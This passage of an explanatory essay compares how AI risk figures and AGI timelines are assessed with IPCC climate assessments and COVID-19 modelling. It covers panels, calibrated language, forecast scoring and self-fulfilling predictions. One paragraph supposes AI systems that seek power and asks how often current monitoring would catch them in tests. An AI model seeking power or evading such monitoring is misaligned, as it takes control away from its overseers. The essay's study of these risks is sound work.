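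The other group is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, the General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States opposed. The members work in a personal capacity and will report every year. The United Nations (2026) released their preliminary report on 1 July and expects the first comprehensive one in 2027.

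The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives no probability of catastrophe, no date range for AGI and no calibrated scale. The panel warns that AI's abilities are advancing faster than the methods for managing its risks, and that this "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It expects progress in short-term, medium-term and long-term stages, with self-improving AI systems in the last, but doesn't assign years to them.

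The panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus. It does so on economics, reporting forecasts that range from a productivity gain of less than 1 percent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if AI automates everything. But its passages on losing control of AI don't mention the experts who find that implausible. The members state that they broadly agree with the report and that nobody has to endorse every point, but they don't identify the points in dispute. Bengio and colleagues describe the disagreement over loss of control more clearly.

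| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final say on the text | Governments and scientists together, for the summary | The writers | The panel's members |
| Role of governments | Comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appointed the members by vote |
| Central estimates | Agreed ranges for quantities such as climate sensitivity | Other people's forecasts of AI's abilities; no percentage for loss of control | Other people's economic forecasts; no percentage for catastrophe |
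| Strength of evidence | Fixed scales for confidence and likelihood | Described in words, with lists of evidence gaps | Described in words, with a list of evidence gaps |
| Disagreement | Lowers the confidence rating or widens the range | Sets out the opposing views and their causes | Detailed on economics, thin on loss of control |

The two AI reports aren't independent. Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, and two of the first report's senior advisers sit on the UN panel, which repeatedly cites that report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore only a little more persuasive than the conclusion of one alone.

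The AI reports don't give a p(doom), but the IPCC doesn't publish a probability that climate change will wipe out humanity either, so it would be unfair to mark the AI reports down for this. They differ from IPCC reports in how they present the smaller findings that such a probability would depend on. For example, the UN's AI panel says that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as AI systems become more autonomous, but doesn't say by how much. IPCC scientists would have to add a confidence level to that claim and point to the evidence behind it. The UN report gives neither in a standard form.

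A clear trail from evidence to conclusion also makes mistakes easier to find. Bengio and colleagues put the yearly gain in the efficiency of training methods at between twofold and sixfold. At the upper end, they write, AI could match today's abilities with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. But four years of sixfold gains give

6⁴ ≈ 1,300

The UN panel presents a forecast of 1.2 percent a year as AI's contribution to American productivity, but its footnote describes the same number as total productivity growth. The IPCC's reviewers also missed an error in its 2007 report, which said that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. That date had no proper scientific basis, and the IPCC didn't retract it until 2010.

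When a panel does not agree on a verdict about the overall danger, journalists quote individuals instead. In the UN's press release, the panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, called the risks to societies, security and "our species" too high. UN News' *'The science is here': UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* repeated this and added the word "already". The panel's report contains no judgement about the human species.

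### Whether AI should copy the IPCC

The best argument for copying the IPCC is legitimacy, because it is awkward for a government to dispute a finding in a negotiation after accepting it line by line. A 2024 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argued for involving UN member states in assessing AI. The case is in one respect stronger for AI than it was for climate change, because most countries, according to the UN panel, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models. Their governments have to rely on somebody else's assessment, so they have good reason to want a part in it.

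Approval also lets governments block content. In 2014 they removed charts of emissions by country income group from an IPCC summary, although the charts stayed in the longer report. If the UN panel needed the same unanimous approval, the United States could block any sentence it disliked. The United States voted against the panel's membership and hosts about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters.

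The IPCC's climate sensitivity range is almost the same as the range that Sherwood and colleagues calculated without government approval. This gives little support to some people's worry that the approval process pushes the IPCC towards cautious estimates because the mildest wording is the easiest to agree on. The episode of the charts suggests that governments influence what appears in the summary more than they influence the physical estimates. An AI panel would have few estimates as well grounded as climate sensitivity, so its wording would be easier to bargain over.

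Speed is a bigger problem, because an AI assessment can go out of date in months. The IPCC's sixth cycle ran from October 2015 to March 2023, almost seven and a half years, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the dispute over the next IPCC reports. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited experts who gave AI a 50 percent chance of solving 75 percent of the undergraduate-level problems in the difficult mathematics test FrontierMath by 2030. By the time the UN panel reported in July, the best score across the test's three main levels was already 88 percent.

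The IPCC's governments can't agree on when to publish the Seventh Assessment Report. The main question is whether all three parts should be ready in 2028, when countries will review their progress under the Paris Agreement. The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia and India asked for a delay until 2029. Those who prefer a later date say that governments need more time to review the drafts, according to *IPCC-63 Reveals Entrenched Positions on AR7 Workplan* by IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, presents the earlier date as the political one because it would compress the work into less than three years to fit a diplomatic calendar.

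Bomzan lists the four timetables that were still under discussion in October 2026. Under all four, the physical science part comes out in April or May 2028, so the disagreement is over when to publish the parts on the effects of warming and on cutting emissions. At the start of December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports. They had already failed to settle it at six meetings in a row, which shows that governments can delay an assessment for years without disputing its figures.

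The IPCC also depends on published research, whereas much of the evidence about AI is private. Anyone can download temperature records, but the UN panel notes that even government experts mostly see only the AI data that developers choose to share. Bengio and colleagues invited Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies to review their report. This may have corrected some errors, but reviewers don't have to share unpublished results. A panel that waited for published studies would know less about the newest systems than the companies' own staff.

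SPI-M's modellers used hospital data that the public couldn't see. An AI panel could arrange similar access to private data with companies or with the government institutes that test their models. It would then have to persuade outsiders to trust conclusions they couldn't check, as SAGE did in the spring of 2020. Publishing the methods and the range of estimates immediately would help, even if some of the data stayed secret.

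AI assessors could adopt parts of the IPCC's system without adopting all of it. Calibrated language doesn't require government approval, so both groups could use it in their next reports. Governments could limit line-by-line approval to a short statement every few years, for use in negotiations. For quantities that change quickly, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, SPI-M is a better model than the IPCC. A small group could compare the competing estimates every month or two and publish an agreed range.

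### An agreed figure or a recorded spread

Under the IPCC's rules, an AI panel probably couldn't publish an agreed p(doom). Researchers have no direct measurements of the risk, poorly understand the processes behind it, and disagree about its size. In such cases, the IPCC's guidance tells scientists to describe only the evidence and the level of agreement. More discussion might not bring researchers closer to agreement, since it barely changed participants' views in the 2022 forecasting tournament. A panel could still average its members' opinions, but the result would depend on who was on the panel.

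In 2013 the IPCC declined to give a best estimate of climate sensitivity because different kinds of evidence pointed to different values. It still gave a range, since the evidence made very low and very high values improbable. For the risk of extinction by AI, no evidence yet rules out most of the range of estimates that informed people defend. A panel could agree on a range that covered all these estimates, but a range that wide would be of little use to a government.

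Calibrated language would also work badly for this kind of risk. In the IPCC's table, the 3 percent estimate from the tournament's AI experts would be "very unlikely". Many readers would find that reassuring, although few would board a plane with a 3 percent chance of crashing. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from 1 percent down to zero, so it can't distinguish a risk that justifies enormous spending from one that justifies none. Mastrandrea and colleagues recognise part of the problem, warning that people read likelihood words differently when the consequences are severe, and they prefer exact probabilities where the evidence allows them.

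The guidance suggests separating causes from effects when a severe outcome would follow from an uncertain cause, because scientists may know far more about the effect than about its cause. This could help an AI panel that can't agree on whether companies will build systems that seek power. The panel might still agree on how often current monitoring would catch such a system in tests, and attach a confidence level to the answer. It would then have an agreed figure for one part of an argument like Carlsmith's, even if the argument's final estimate of 5 percent remained one person's opinion.

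Experts have more room to agree on timelines than on p(doom). The UN panel reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. A panel could assess that range as the IPCC assesses climate sensitivity, then project task length for a stated growth in computing power. Its members would probably still disagree about what task length amounts to AGI, but the panel could publish the date each definition implies and how many members favour each definition.

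## When the figures can be checked

An assessment body earns trust partly by being right about things people can later measure. Climate scientists can compare projections from the 1970s with the warming that followed, and epidemiologists can compare a projection with hospital records within weeks. AI forecasters can check some of their figures as quickly, but not the most quoted ones.

### Old warming projections

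*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures measured afterwards, up to 2017 at the latest. This is a harder test than reproducing past warming, because modellers who already know the measured temperatures can adjust a model until it fits them. Ten projections were consistent with the measured warming, allowing for statistical error. Four showed too much warming and three too little.

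A projection can fail because the model misrepresents the climate or because the modellers assumed the wrong emissions. To tell these apart, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each projection warmed for a given increase in the heat that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap:

warming per doubling of carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (warming ÷ increase in trapped heat)

"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" compares 17 projections with measured warming. For each projection, it divides the projected warming by the projected change in forcing, which is the extra heat in watts per square metre, and multiplies the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It then applies the same formula to the measured warming and the estimated change in forcing over the same period. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

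The best-known case is a set of three scenarios that the American climate scientist James Hansen published in 1988 and presented to Congress. The middle one, which Hansen considered the most plausible, warmed 54 percent more than the world did. But Hansen had also assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases, so trapped heat grew 27 percent faster in the scenario than in reality. Dividing one error by the other gives

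1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21

The model therefore warmed about a fifth too much for the heat it received, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

The correction can also make a projection look worse. A 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell closely matched the measured warming but failed the second test. Two errors had cancelled out. The model warmed too much for a given amount of added heat, but it also included too little added heat because it left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

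Scientists repeat these checks every year. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, puts measured warming since 1984 at 0.23°C per decade, against 0.29°C in Hansen's middle scenario. The scenario's rate is now about a quarter too high, down from 54 percent, though part of that drop comes from starting the comparison in a different year. Hausfather's *State of the climate* (2026) reports that 2025 was about 1.44°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, almost exactly the average of 37 recent models. Temperatures from 2023 to 2025 were above the central estimate of the IPCC's projection but generally within its range.

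Global temperature is measured every month, but a single year is a weak test of a climate model because natural swings such as El Niño can raise or lower the temperature by more than a tenth of a degree. The Climate Brink's *Comparing climate models with observations* treats 15 years as the shortest period over which a trend means much. Since 1970, the newest generation of models has simulated warming about 23 percent faster than observed, while the models from around 2004 have been almost exactly right. Over the last two decades, however, the newest models have done better and the older ones have been too cool. Hausfather, who wrote the comparison, thinks it is too early to tell which generation is right about the future.

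The record also covers only the warming so far. It gives good reason to trust the models' basic physics, but nobody has tested them in a world 3°C warmer.

### Scoring the assumptions and the models separately

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub applied the same idea to a much faster process. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it ran 16 rounds of projections, in which four to nine teams modelled the same scenarios for periods of three months to a year. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined low and high values for two uncertain factors, such as how many people would get vaccinated and how easily a new variant would spread. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) checked the 14 published rounds.

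The researchers scored the assumptions first. The 14 rounds contained 28 uncertainties, and the researchers had enough data to check 19. For 14 of those 19, the real value was between the low and high assumptions for most of the period. The scenarios usually failed because of something they left out. In seven rounds, a variant that the organisers hadn't anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection (the median was 16). The teams needed about five weeks of that time to turn a set of scenarios into published results. Omicron spread so quickly that the organisers cancelled one round before releasing it.

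To score the models, Howerton and colleagues kept only the scenarios closest to what happened and dropped all the weeks after an unexpected variant took over. That left 31 percent of the original projections. A 95 percent interval should contain the real number 95 percent of the time. For weekly cases, the typical single model's intervals contained it only about 40 percent of the time, so the teams were badly overconfident even when their assumptions were roughly right. The combined projection's intervals contained it 79 percent of the time. The results for hospital admissions and deaths were almost the same.

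Much of the improvement came from how the organisers combined the models. Suppose one model's range is 1,000 to 2,000 admissions and another's is 3,000 to 5,000. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 2,000 to 3,500, which hides the disagreement. The Hub instead pooled the probabilities, so its combined range would cover almost everything from 1,000 to 5,000. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, found that pooling also produced much wider ranges than averaging in a European project.

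Separate scores for assumptions and projections help to explain particular failures. The Delta scenarios assumed roughly the right transmissibility, but the models still missed the timing and size of the wave, probably because vaccine protection faded faster than expected and people changed their behaviour. For the first Omicron wave, both the assumptions and the projections were good, and the teams had early data from South Africa. Across all rounds, the combined projection correctly predicted only 24 percent of the increases in cases, admissions and deaths, the changes hospitals most need to know about.

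The Hub's projections, like Mitchell's, could be right for the wrong reasons. If the models had been well calibrated, the scenarios closest to reality should have produced the best projections, but they did so in only 57 percent of comparisons.

Most AI surveys don't specify what respondents should assume, so nobody can score their forecasts this way. If AGI hasn't arrived by a respondent's date, the technology may have been harder than expected, investors may have lost interest, or governments may have intervened. The AI Futures Project does say that its dates assume no government slows AI development. If a government did, those dates could no longer be tested, just as a COVID-19 scenario stopped being useful when a new variant appeared.

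### Milestones that come due in months

Some AI figures are much easier to check than others. People can check predictions about a test score or a company's revenue within months, with little dispute over the result. Predictions of when AGI will arrive are harder to check because people disagree about what counts as AGI, and if a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be alive to confirm it.

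The milestone forecasts now have a substantial record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172 in the institute's 2022 tournament. On four questions about AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
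| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because they all depend on how fast language models improved. A forecaster who misjudged that would get all four wrong. The forecasters were not too cautious about technology in general, since they expected equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as it did.

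Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. Hausfather and colleagues and the Hub's evaluators compared the projections they evaluated with an assumption of no change, and both sets beat it comfortably. The comparison is a little unfair to the tournament, because many of its questions concerned slow trends or rare events, for which "no change" is a very good guess.

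People who follow AI closely did better in a survey of predictions for 2025. According to Epoch AI, half of the 421 respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
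| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Survey respondents predicted the test scores fairly well but were far off on revenue and public concern, which bear more directly on how AI affects society. The survey is also little help in choosing between AGI timelines, which can differ by decades even among people who agree on next year's test scores. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

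Events in 2026 mostly came sooner than forecasters expected. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel to forecast the longest software task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

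Mathematics brought a larger surprise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that two months later the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. These results are consistent with a 60 percent forecast, but they came early. If the experts had thought the breakthrough equally likely in every year, 60 percent over 15 years would mean a chance of about 6 percent in the first year. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes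 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the Riemann proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

Todd scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. Events the leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

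Other scorekeepers' results are less favorable to the optimists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, of which only one came true. But its editors choose the most prominent public claims, and a spectacular prediction is more likely to make news if it is for next year than for 2050, so such a collection will tend to contain forecasts that were too early. Because the surveys asked everyone the same question, they are better evidence of what informed people believed.

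Some forecasters grade their own predictions. The annual State of AI Report's *Predictions* counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among the 59 predictions in its 2018 to 2024 editions. These predictions carry no probabilities, so the record can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated. Getting half right would be impressive if the predictions were long shots, but poor if they were near-certainties. A grade can also depend on which version of a forecast is checked. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the length of coding tasks that AI can do was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one central run of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph it had originally published, which contained an error. The first comparison suggests that the forecast was accurate, and the second that it was about 50 percent too fast.

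### When AGI counts as reached

Whoever writes a question about AGI has to decide in advance who or what will settle it. One option is a fixed test, such as the graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science that the forecasting platform Metaculus uses to settle whether machines will reach "intelligence parity" with people by 2040. A system can pass every exam without being able to do a physicist's job. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agree with the platform's 96 percent forecast but think the definition is so weak that the answer hardly matters.

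Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, so the outcome depended on one person's judgement. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance by 2030, and the experts gave it 9 percent. Bostrom can consider evidence that no exam covers, but participants had to predict his opinion as well as the technology.

The institute's newer panel settles the matter by majority vote, under detailed criteria. The result depends less on one person, but panelists still have to predict other people's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most colleagues won't agree it has arrived until 2045 should answer 2045. Such answers are easy to misreport. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, the institute revised its report after a critic found an error in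 how it had presented a question of this type.

The criteria will matter more as AI's abilities become more uneven. Exam-based definitions depend on what AI does best, so a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis looks like AGI. The same system could fail the panel's definition, even if both are applied honestly, because the panel's covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including those AI does worst. Sarma and colleagues add that some definitions concern what AI can do, others whether companies use it, and others whether it has transformed society. These can happen years apart.

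Climate scientists also disagree about when the world crosses a threshold, but within narrower limits. According to Hausfather, eight research groups put the warming in 2025 at anything from 1.33°C to 1.53°C, mainly because they estimate nineteenth-century temperatures differently. At the recent warming rate of about 0.27°C per decade, this difference would move the date of a crossing by

0.20 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 0.7 decades

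or about seven years. When the groups use a common starting point, their figures differ by only 0.06°C, or about two years. The two wordings in the survey of AI researchers moved the date by 69 years, and no better thermometer can reduce that gap.

### What survival would show

Imagine that one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 1 percent, and that an observer trusts them equally. If humanity is still alive in 2100, the first forecaster had given that outcome 90 percent and the second 99 percent. The observer's trust in the first should then fall from 50 percent to

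0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%

Waiting seventy years would hardly change anything. If humanity died out, the evidence would strongly favour the first forecaster, but nobody would be alive to see it. Survival could discredit only very high estimates, such as a 99.9 percent chance of extinction by 2100.

People can check forecasts of catastrophes that would leave survivors. They could score the standing panel's estimates for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but only after a long wait or a disaster. They will probably learn something sooner from its forecasts of an event that kills at least 50 people.

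Researchers have looked for ways to reward good forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used, forecasters earn points for predicting one another's answers. In trials on the effects of COVID-19 policies, this worked about as well as ordinary scoring. It relies on forecasters having no better way to predict one another's answers than to work out the true answer. Narayanan and Kapoor object that participants in the next tournament can stay close to the 2022 medians, which are now public. The estimates might then converge even if nobody has learned more about the risk.

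### The forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a long record on other questions can't show which forecasters to trust about extinction, because the usual scoring rules barely penalize overestimates of very small chances. One common rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Another, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

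They imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event. The perfect forecaster always reports that chance, and the cautious forecaster does the same but never answers below 1 percent. The true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, so the two give different answers to only one question in a hundred.

Even there, the difference is small. For an event with a true chance of 0.1 percent, the perfect forecaster's logarithmic score is better by about 0.009 if the event doesn't happen. If it does happen, the cautious forecaster's score is better by 2.3, which cancels the perfect forecaster's gains from about 250 questions.

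In the thought experiment, the two forecasters answer *different* questions. One may simply get an easier list, and that kind of luck has to average out before the tiny difference in skill becomes visible. With e for the 1 percent floor, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that a 95 percent chance of ranking the two correctly takes roughly

1 ÷ e⁴ = 100 million questions under the logarithmic score

1 ÷ e⁶ = 1 trillion questions under the Brier score

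These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. A fuller calculation gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion, so the argument is slightly understated on its own terms.

But organisers of a tournament usually give everyone the same questions. Then the luck of the list affects both forecasters equally and cancels out. On 99 questions in a hundred their answers and scores are identical, and only the remaining one adds any noise. The number of questions needed for a 95 percent chance of ranking them correctly is

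2.7 × variance of the difference ÷ (average difference)²

where the difference is between the two scores on a single question.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | e²/4 = 0.000025 | e³/3 ≈ 0.00000033 |
| Variance of the difference | e²/4 = 0.000025 | e⁴/3 ≈ 0.0000000033 |
| Questions needed | About 110,000 | About 80,000 |

Roughly 100,000 questions are therefore enough under either rule. Nearly all of them are still wasted, because the two forecasters agree on them. If the organisers ask only about events with true chances below 1 percent, they need a hundredth as many, or about 1,000.

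A count shows why so few are enough. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 percent, about five of 1,000 events will happen, but the cautious forecaster, who answers 1 percent every time, expects ten. Larger exaggerations show up with fewer events. Someone who gives 1 percent to events with a true chance of one in a million would expect about three of 300 to happen and would almost certainly see none.

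A tournament on rare events could detect systematic overestimation of small risks, for example by asking whether each of many banks will fail this year or each of many volcanoes will erupt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling such overestimation "simply empirically undetectable". Such a tournament would need far more questions than the 172 used in 2022, and they would have to be largely independent, because a financial crisis can bring down many banks at once. It would work best for fairly large risks. To catch a forecaster who never goes below 0.01 percent, organisers would need about 100,000 questions about even rarer events.

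Such a tournament might show that AI experts exaggerate small risks in general, or that superforecasters underestimate them. Either result would be useful, since the gap between the two groups on extinction is in the range where the test works. But neither would show who is right about AI, because someone can forecast bank failures very well and know nothing about whether people can control a superhuman machine. Adding more questions wouldn't answer that objection, which Narayanan and Kapoor also make. The tournament's results so far support it, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

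Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates upward. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who puts the chance of an event at zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens, which they think gives an unsure forecaster reason to choose a number near the top of their range. They are right about the danger of answering zero, but their case that scoring inflates estimates is weaker. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 2 percent or almost nothing. Under both scoring rules, the forecaster can expect the best score by answering about 1 percent, the average of the two. An insurer would use the same number, so it is not an exaggeration, although readers may mistake it for the value the forecaster thinks most likely.

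### Public credit

Few people calculate Brier scores, but they do remember who said what, and a date is much easier to hold against someone than a percentage. The four misses on the AI Forecast Ledger are Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about AI replacing radiologists, Dario Amodei's about AI writing 90 percent of code, Elon Musk's about AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce. Less famous people's misses are recorded too. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false an anonymous account's prediction that AI would score 75 percent on the test Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, when the best score was about 37 percent.

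Nobody could keep a similar list of wrong p(doom) figures, because each year without a catastrophe is compatible with 10 percent, 1 percent and 0.01 percent. Precautions encouraged by the higher figures may also have helped prevent one. Someone who wants to warn the public therefore risks their reputation less by giving a percentage than by giving a year. People who want to reassure the public are protected in the same way, unless AI causes a disaster and the survivors remember who called the risk negligible.

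The public can also judge date forecasts unfairly. A forecaster whose median date for AGI is 2030 gives a 50 percent chance that it will come later or never. Reaching 2031 without AGI wouldn't refute that forecast, although critics will probably say it does. About half of a well-calibrated forecaster's median dates should pass before the predicted event happens, if it happens at all.

Forecasters get less criticism for dates that turn out too late than for dates that turn out too early. If a predicted year ends and nothing has happened, anyone can see that the forecast was wrong. But when something happens decades earlier than predicted, people pay attention to the event, and somebody has to search old surveys to find out who thought it was far away. Todd wrote in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers said the article repeated company hype. By October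 2026, the article's estimates of AI progress had turned out too low.

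## Who issues the figures and how they change the outcome

Checking a figure is even harder when people act on it, because their reaction changes what happens. An epidemiologist who predicts a high death toll may frighten people into staying at home, so fewer die. A forecaster who says AGI is close may attract investment that brings it closer. Who publishes a figure therefore matters, because they may benefit from the reaction.

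Suppose that 500,000 people would die in an epidemic if nobody gave a warning, and that for every 100,000 deaths a forecaster announces, people take enough care to prevent 25,000. Then

deaths = 500,000 − 0.25 × announced deaths

A forecaster who announces 500,000 will look wrong, because only 375,000 people will die. The only announcement that comes true is

500,000 ÷ 1.25 = 400,000

because it allows for its own effect. In a real epidemic nobody knows the 0.25 in advance. A conditional projection avoids the problem by stating how many would die if people didn't react.

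The direction and speed of the reaction vary between the three fields.

| Figure | Whose reaction matters most | Likely effect | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in an epidemic | The public and ministers | Fewer deaths | Days or weeks |
| Warming by 2100 | Governments and energy companies | Less warming | Decades |
| Date of AGI | Investors, AI companies and governments | Earlier if it attracts money, later if it prompts regulation | Months or years |
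| Chance of an AI catastrophe | AI companies and governments | Lower if it prompts precautions, higher if it draws more developers into a race | Months or years |

### Report 9 and the British lockdown

Imperial College published Report 9, with its figure of 510,000 deaths, on 16 March 2020. The British government announced school closures two days later, closed pubs and entertainment venues on 20 March and ordered people to stay at home on 23 March. By August 2022 the United Kingdom had recorded nearly 187,000 deaths from COVID-19.

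The projection of 510,000 deaths is for a single epidemic in which nobody reacts, while the 187,000 deaths that followed cover more than two years of lockdowns, new variants and vaccines. The difference of about 323,000 therefore measures neither the projection's error nor the number of lives saved. The same restrictions and the same 187,000 deaths could have followed an accurate projection or one that was much too high.

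The government's orders also don't explain everything people did. On 10 March the epidemiologist Steven Riley warned fellow government advisers that the existing policy would overwhelm intensive care, and that frightened people would then cut their contacts without being told to. To measure the lockdown's effect, researchers would have to compare what happened with an epidemic in which people protected themselves voluntarily, which would probably have killed fewer than 510,000 people.

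It is also unclear how much Report 9 caused the lockdown. *Domesticating models* (Engelmann, Montgomery and colleagues, 2022) analysed 111 articles about COVID-19 modelling in eight British newspapers from January to March 2020. In January and February, journalists treated the models as speculation. In early March, ministers cited modelling to justify waiting for the best moment to act, and most newspapers accepted this. From 13 March, journalists increasingly asked why Britain wasn't following Italy into lockdown, and scientists demanded to see the government's models. After 16 March, almost every newspaper credited the Imperial modellers with changing the government's mind, although Prime Minister Boris Johnson hadn't mentioned their report in his speech that day.

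Engelmann and colleagues conclude that the press partly created the models' guiding role after the fact. Newspapers stopped mentioning that the same modellers had supported the earlier policy of delay, and the public came to believe that models had guided the government all along. But the modelling did have some influence. Several teams confirmed Riley's argument within a week, and SAGE changed its advice on 16 March. The study can't determine how much the modelling mattered compared with the news from Italy, because it relies on newspapers and official papers, which don't record everything ministers were thinking.

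The size of a figure is a poor guide to how people will react to it. According to the study, the government's modelling group had already calculated a worst case of 520,000 deaths by late February, and newspapers were reporting tolls in the hundreds of thousands with little alarm. Three weeks later, almost the same number preceded a lockdown. By then people had seen Italian hospitals in turmoil, and modellers were warning that British ones would be overwhelmed too.

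### Slower effects on the climate

A climate projection can't change behaviour enough to affect the temperature within a week, because governments have to pass policies, companies have to replace power stations, and carbon dioxide already emitted stays in the air. Warnings from scientists probably contributed to the fall in projected warming since 2015, but nobody can say how much, because governments also supported solar power to create jobs and reduce fuel imports.

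A climate projection is easier to check than an epidemic projection after people react to it, because scientists can correct it for the emissions that actually followed. Hansen's 1988 scenarios overestimated halocarbons, partly because governments later restricted these gases to protect the ozone layer, but scientists could still test the model fairly. Most AI timelines can't be corrected this way.

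### Timelines as targets

An AI timeline can bring about the event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts of early AGI attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while forecasts of distant AGI may reduce investment or make people complacent. Their main example is Moore's Law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry then built its technology plans around continued doubling, and companies feared falling behind if they missed the target. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

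AGI timelines are only partly comparable to Moore's Law. That law gave engineers a number to reach by a certain year, and each company could check whether it was on course. But nobody can work out what to build from a date for AGI. The length of tasks AI can complete would make a better target, because developers can measure it and try to keep up with the trend.

If timeline forecasts do raise investment, then investment is weaker evidence for those forecasts. Sarma and colleagues list both capital investment and the shift towards earlier dates among their most robust signals of AI progress. But investors may have read the forecasts, and forecasters follow investment, so treating the two as separate signals may count the same belief twice. Forecasters who predict too early a date may also get too much credit for accuracy, because the money they attract moves the real date towards their prediction.

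Sarma and colleagues don't measure how much AI timelines have changed spending, which would be difficult. A better AI system shortens people's timelines and attracts investors, so spending would rise as timelines shortened even if no investor had read a forecast. Companies also don't simply spend according to their leaders' forecasts. The interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* discusses whether Anthropic, which Amodei runs, is buying too little computing power for a company that expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. A company that buys computers for an early date still has to pay for them if the date is wrong, so its budget may be a better guide to its beliefs than its leader's interviews.

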